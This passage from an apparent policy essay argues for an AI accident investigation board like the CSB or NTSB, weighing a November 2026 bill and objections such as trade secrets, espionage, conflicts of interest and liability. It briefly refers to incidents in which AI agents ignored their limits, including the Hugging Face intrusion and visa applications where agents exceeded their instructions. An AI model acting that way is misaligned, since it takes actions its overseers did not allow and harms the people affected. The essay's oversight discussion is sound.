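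In November 2026 members of both parties proposed a replacement. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on the bill on November 18, along with proposals for safeguards on the federal government's own AI agents. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to introduce it again. The earlier board's history suggests judging any such bill by whether the new board could issue subpoenas and whether a future administration could dismiss its members at will.

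There is some political support for acting. The day after that report, a group of House members started an AI safety caucus, citing the Hugging Face intrusion. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus wants developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers together after an incident. Such briefings would be faster than a board investigation, but lawmakers would hear only what the developer chose to tell them.

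### Objections to an AI accident board

Trade secrets are a more serious problem in AI than at a refinery. A rival would need years and a lot of money to copy a refinery, but could adopt a training method as soon as it read the details. Spreading such methods could also speed up the development of dangerous models. This is a good reason to keep some evidence private, but not to let the company choose which evidence. Under the CSB's rules, a company has to persuade the board that information should be kept private. An AI board could have the same rule. It could publish the causes in general terms and share the full evidence only with Congress and other investigators who have clearance to see it.

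A board that kept transcripts, details of security flaws and model weights from several companies would also be a target for spies. It could avoid much of this risk by examining the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, as the Hugging Face investigators did. It would then need a legal right to stay there, and control over its own notes and copies of key evidence.

Few people have the skills for this work, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government agency can. Many who work outside the companies still have close ties to them. METR took part in the Hugging Face investigation and now has assignments at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest.

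After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board invites the manufacturer and the airline to contribute technical experts, who help collect the facts. It doesn't allow them to send lawyers, and its own staff write the analysis. An AI board could borrow engineers from the developer on the same terms, but it would still need enough experts of its own to notice when the developer's engineers were wrong or leaving something out.

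Legal liability may be the hardest objection to answer. As Hoefer notes, a candid report can show exactly what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which helps plaintiffs and prosecutors as much as people trying to prevent the next accident. Keeping a board's conclusions out of court would not protect a company's internal messages, and protecting those too could leave victims unable to prove their case. The CSB's compromise, which protects the analysis but not the facts, seems about right, even though some witnesses will stay guarded.

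AI may not need a separate board. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a new agency could take years to become competent. Congress could instead give the job to an existing agency, or combine AI and cybersecurity under one board, as the November bill proposes. The Hugging Face intrusion would suit a combined board because it was both a break-in and a case of agents ignoring their limits. The visa applications would fit only if the law also covered agents that exceed their instructions without hacking anything. The CSB spent years in court over accidents at the edge of its jurisdiction, so it would be worth defining which incidents the law covers before the first investigation.
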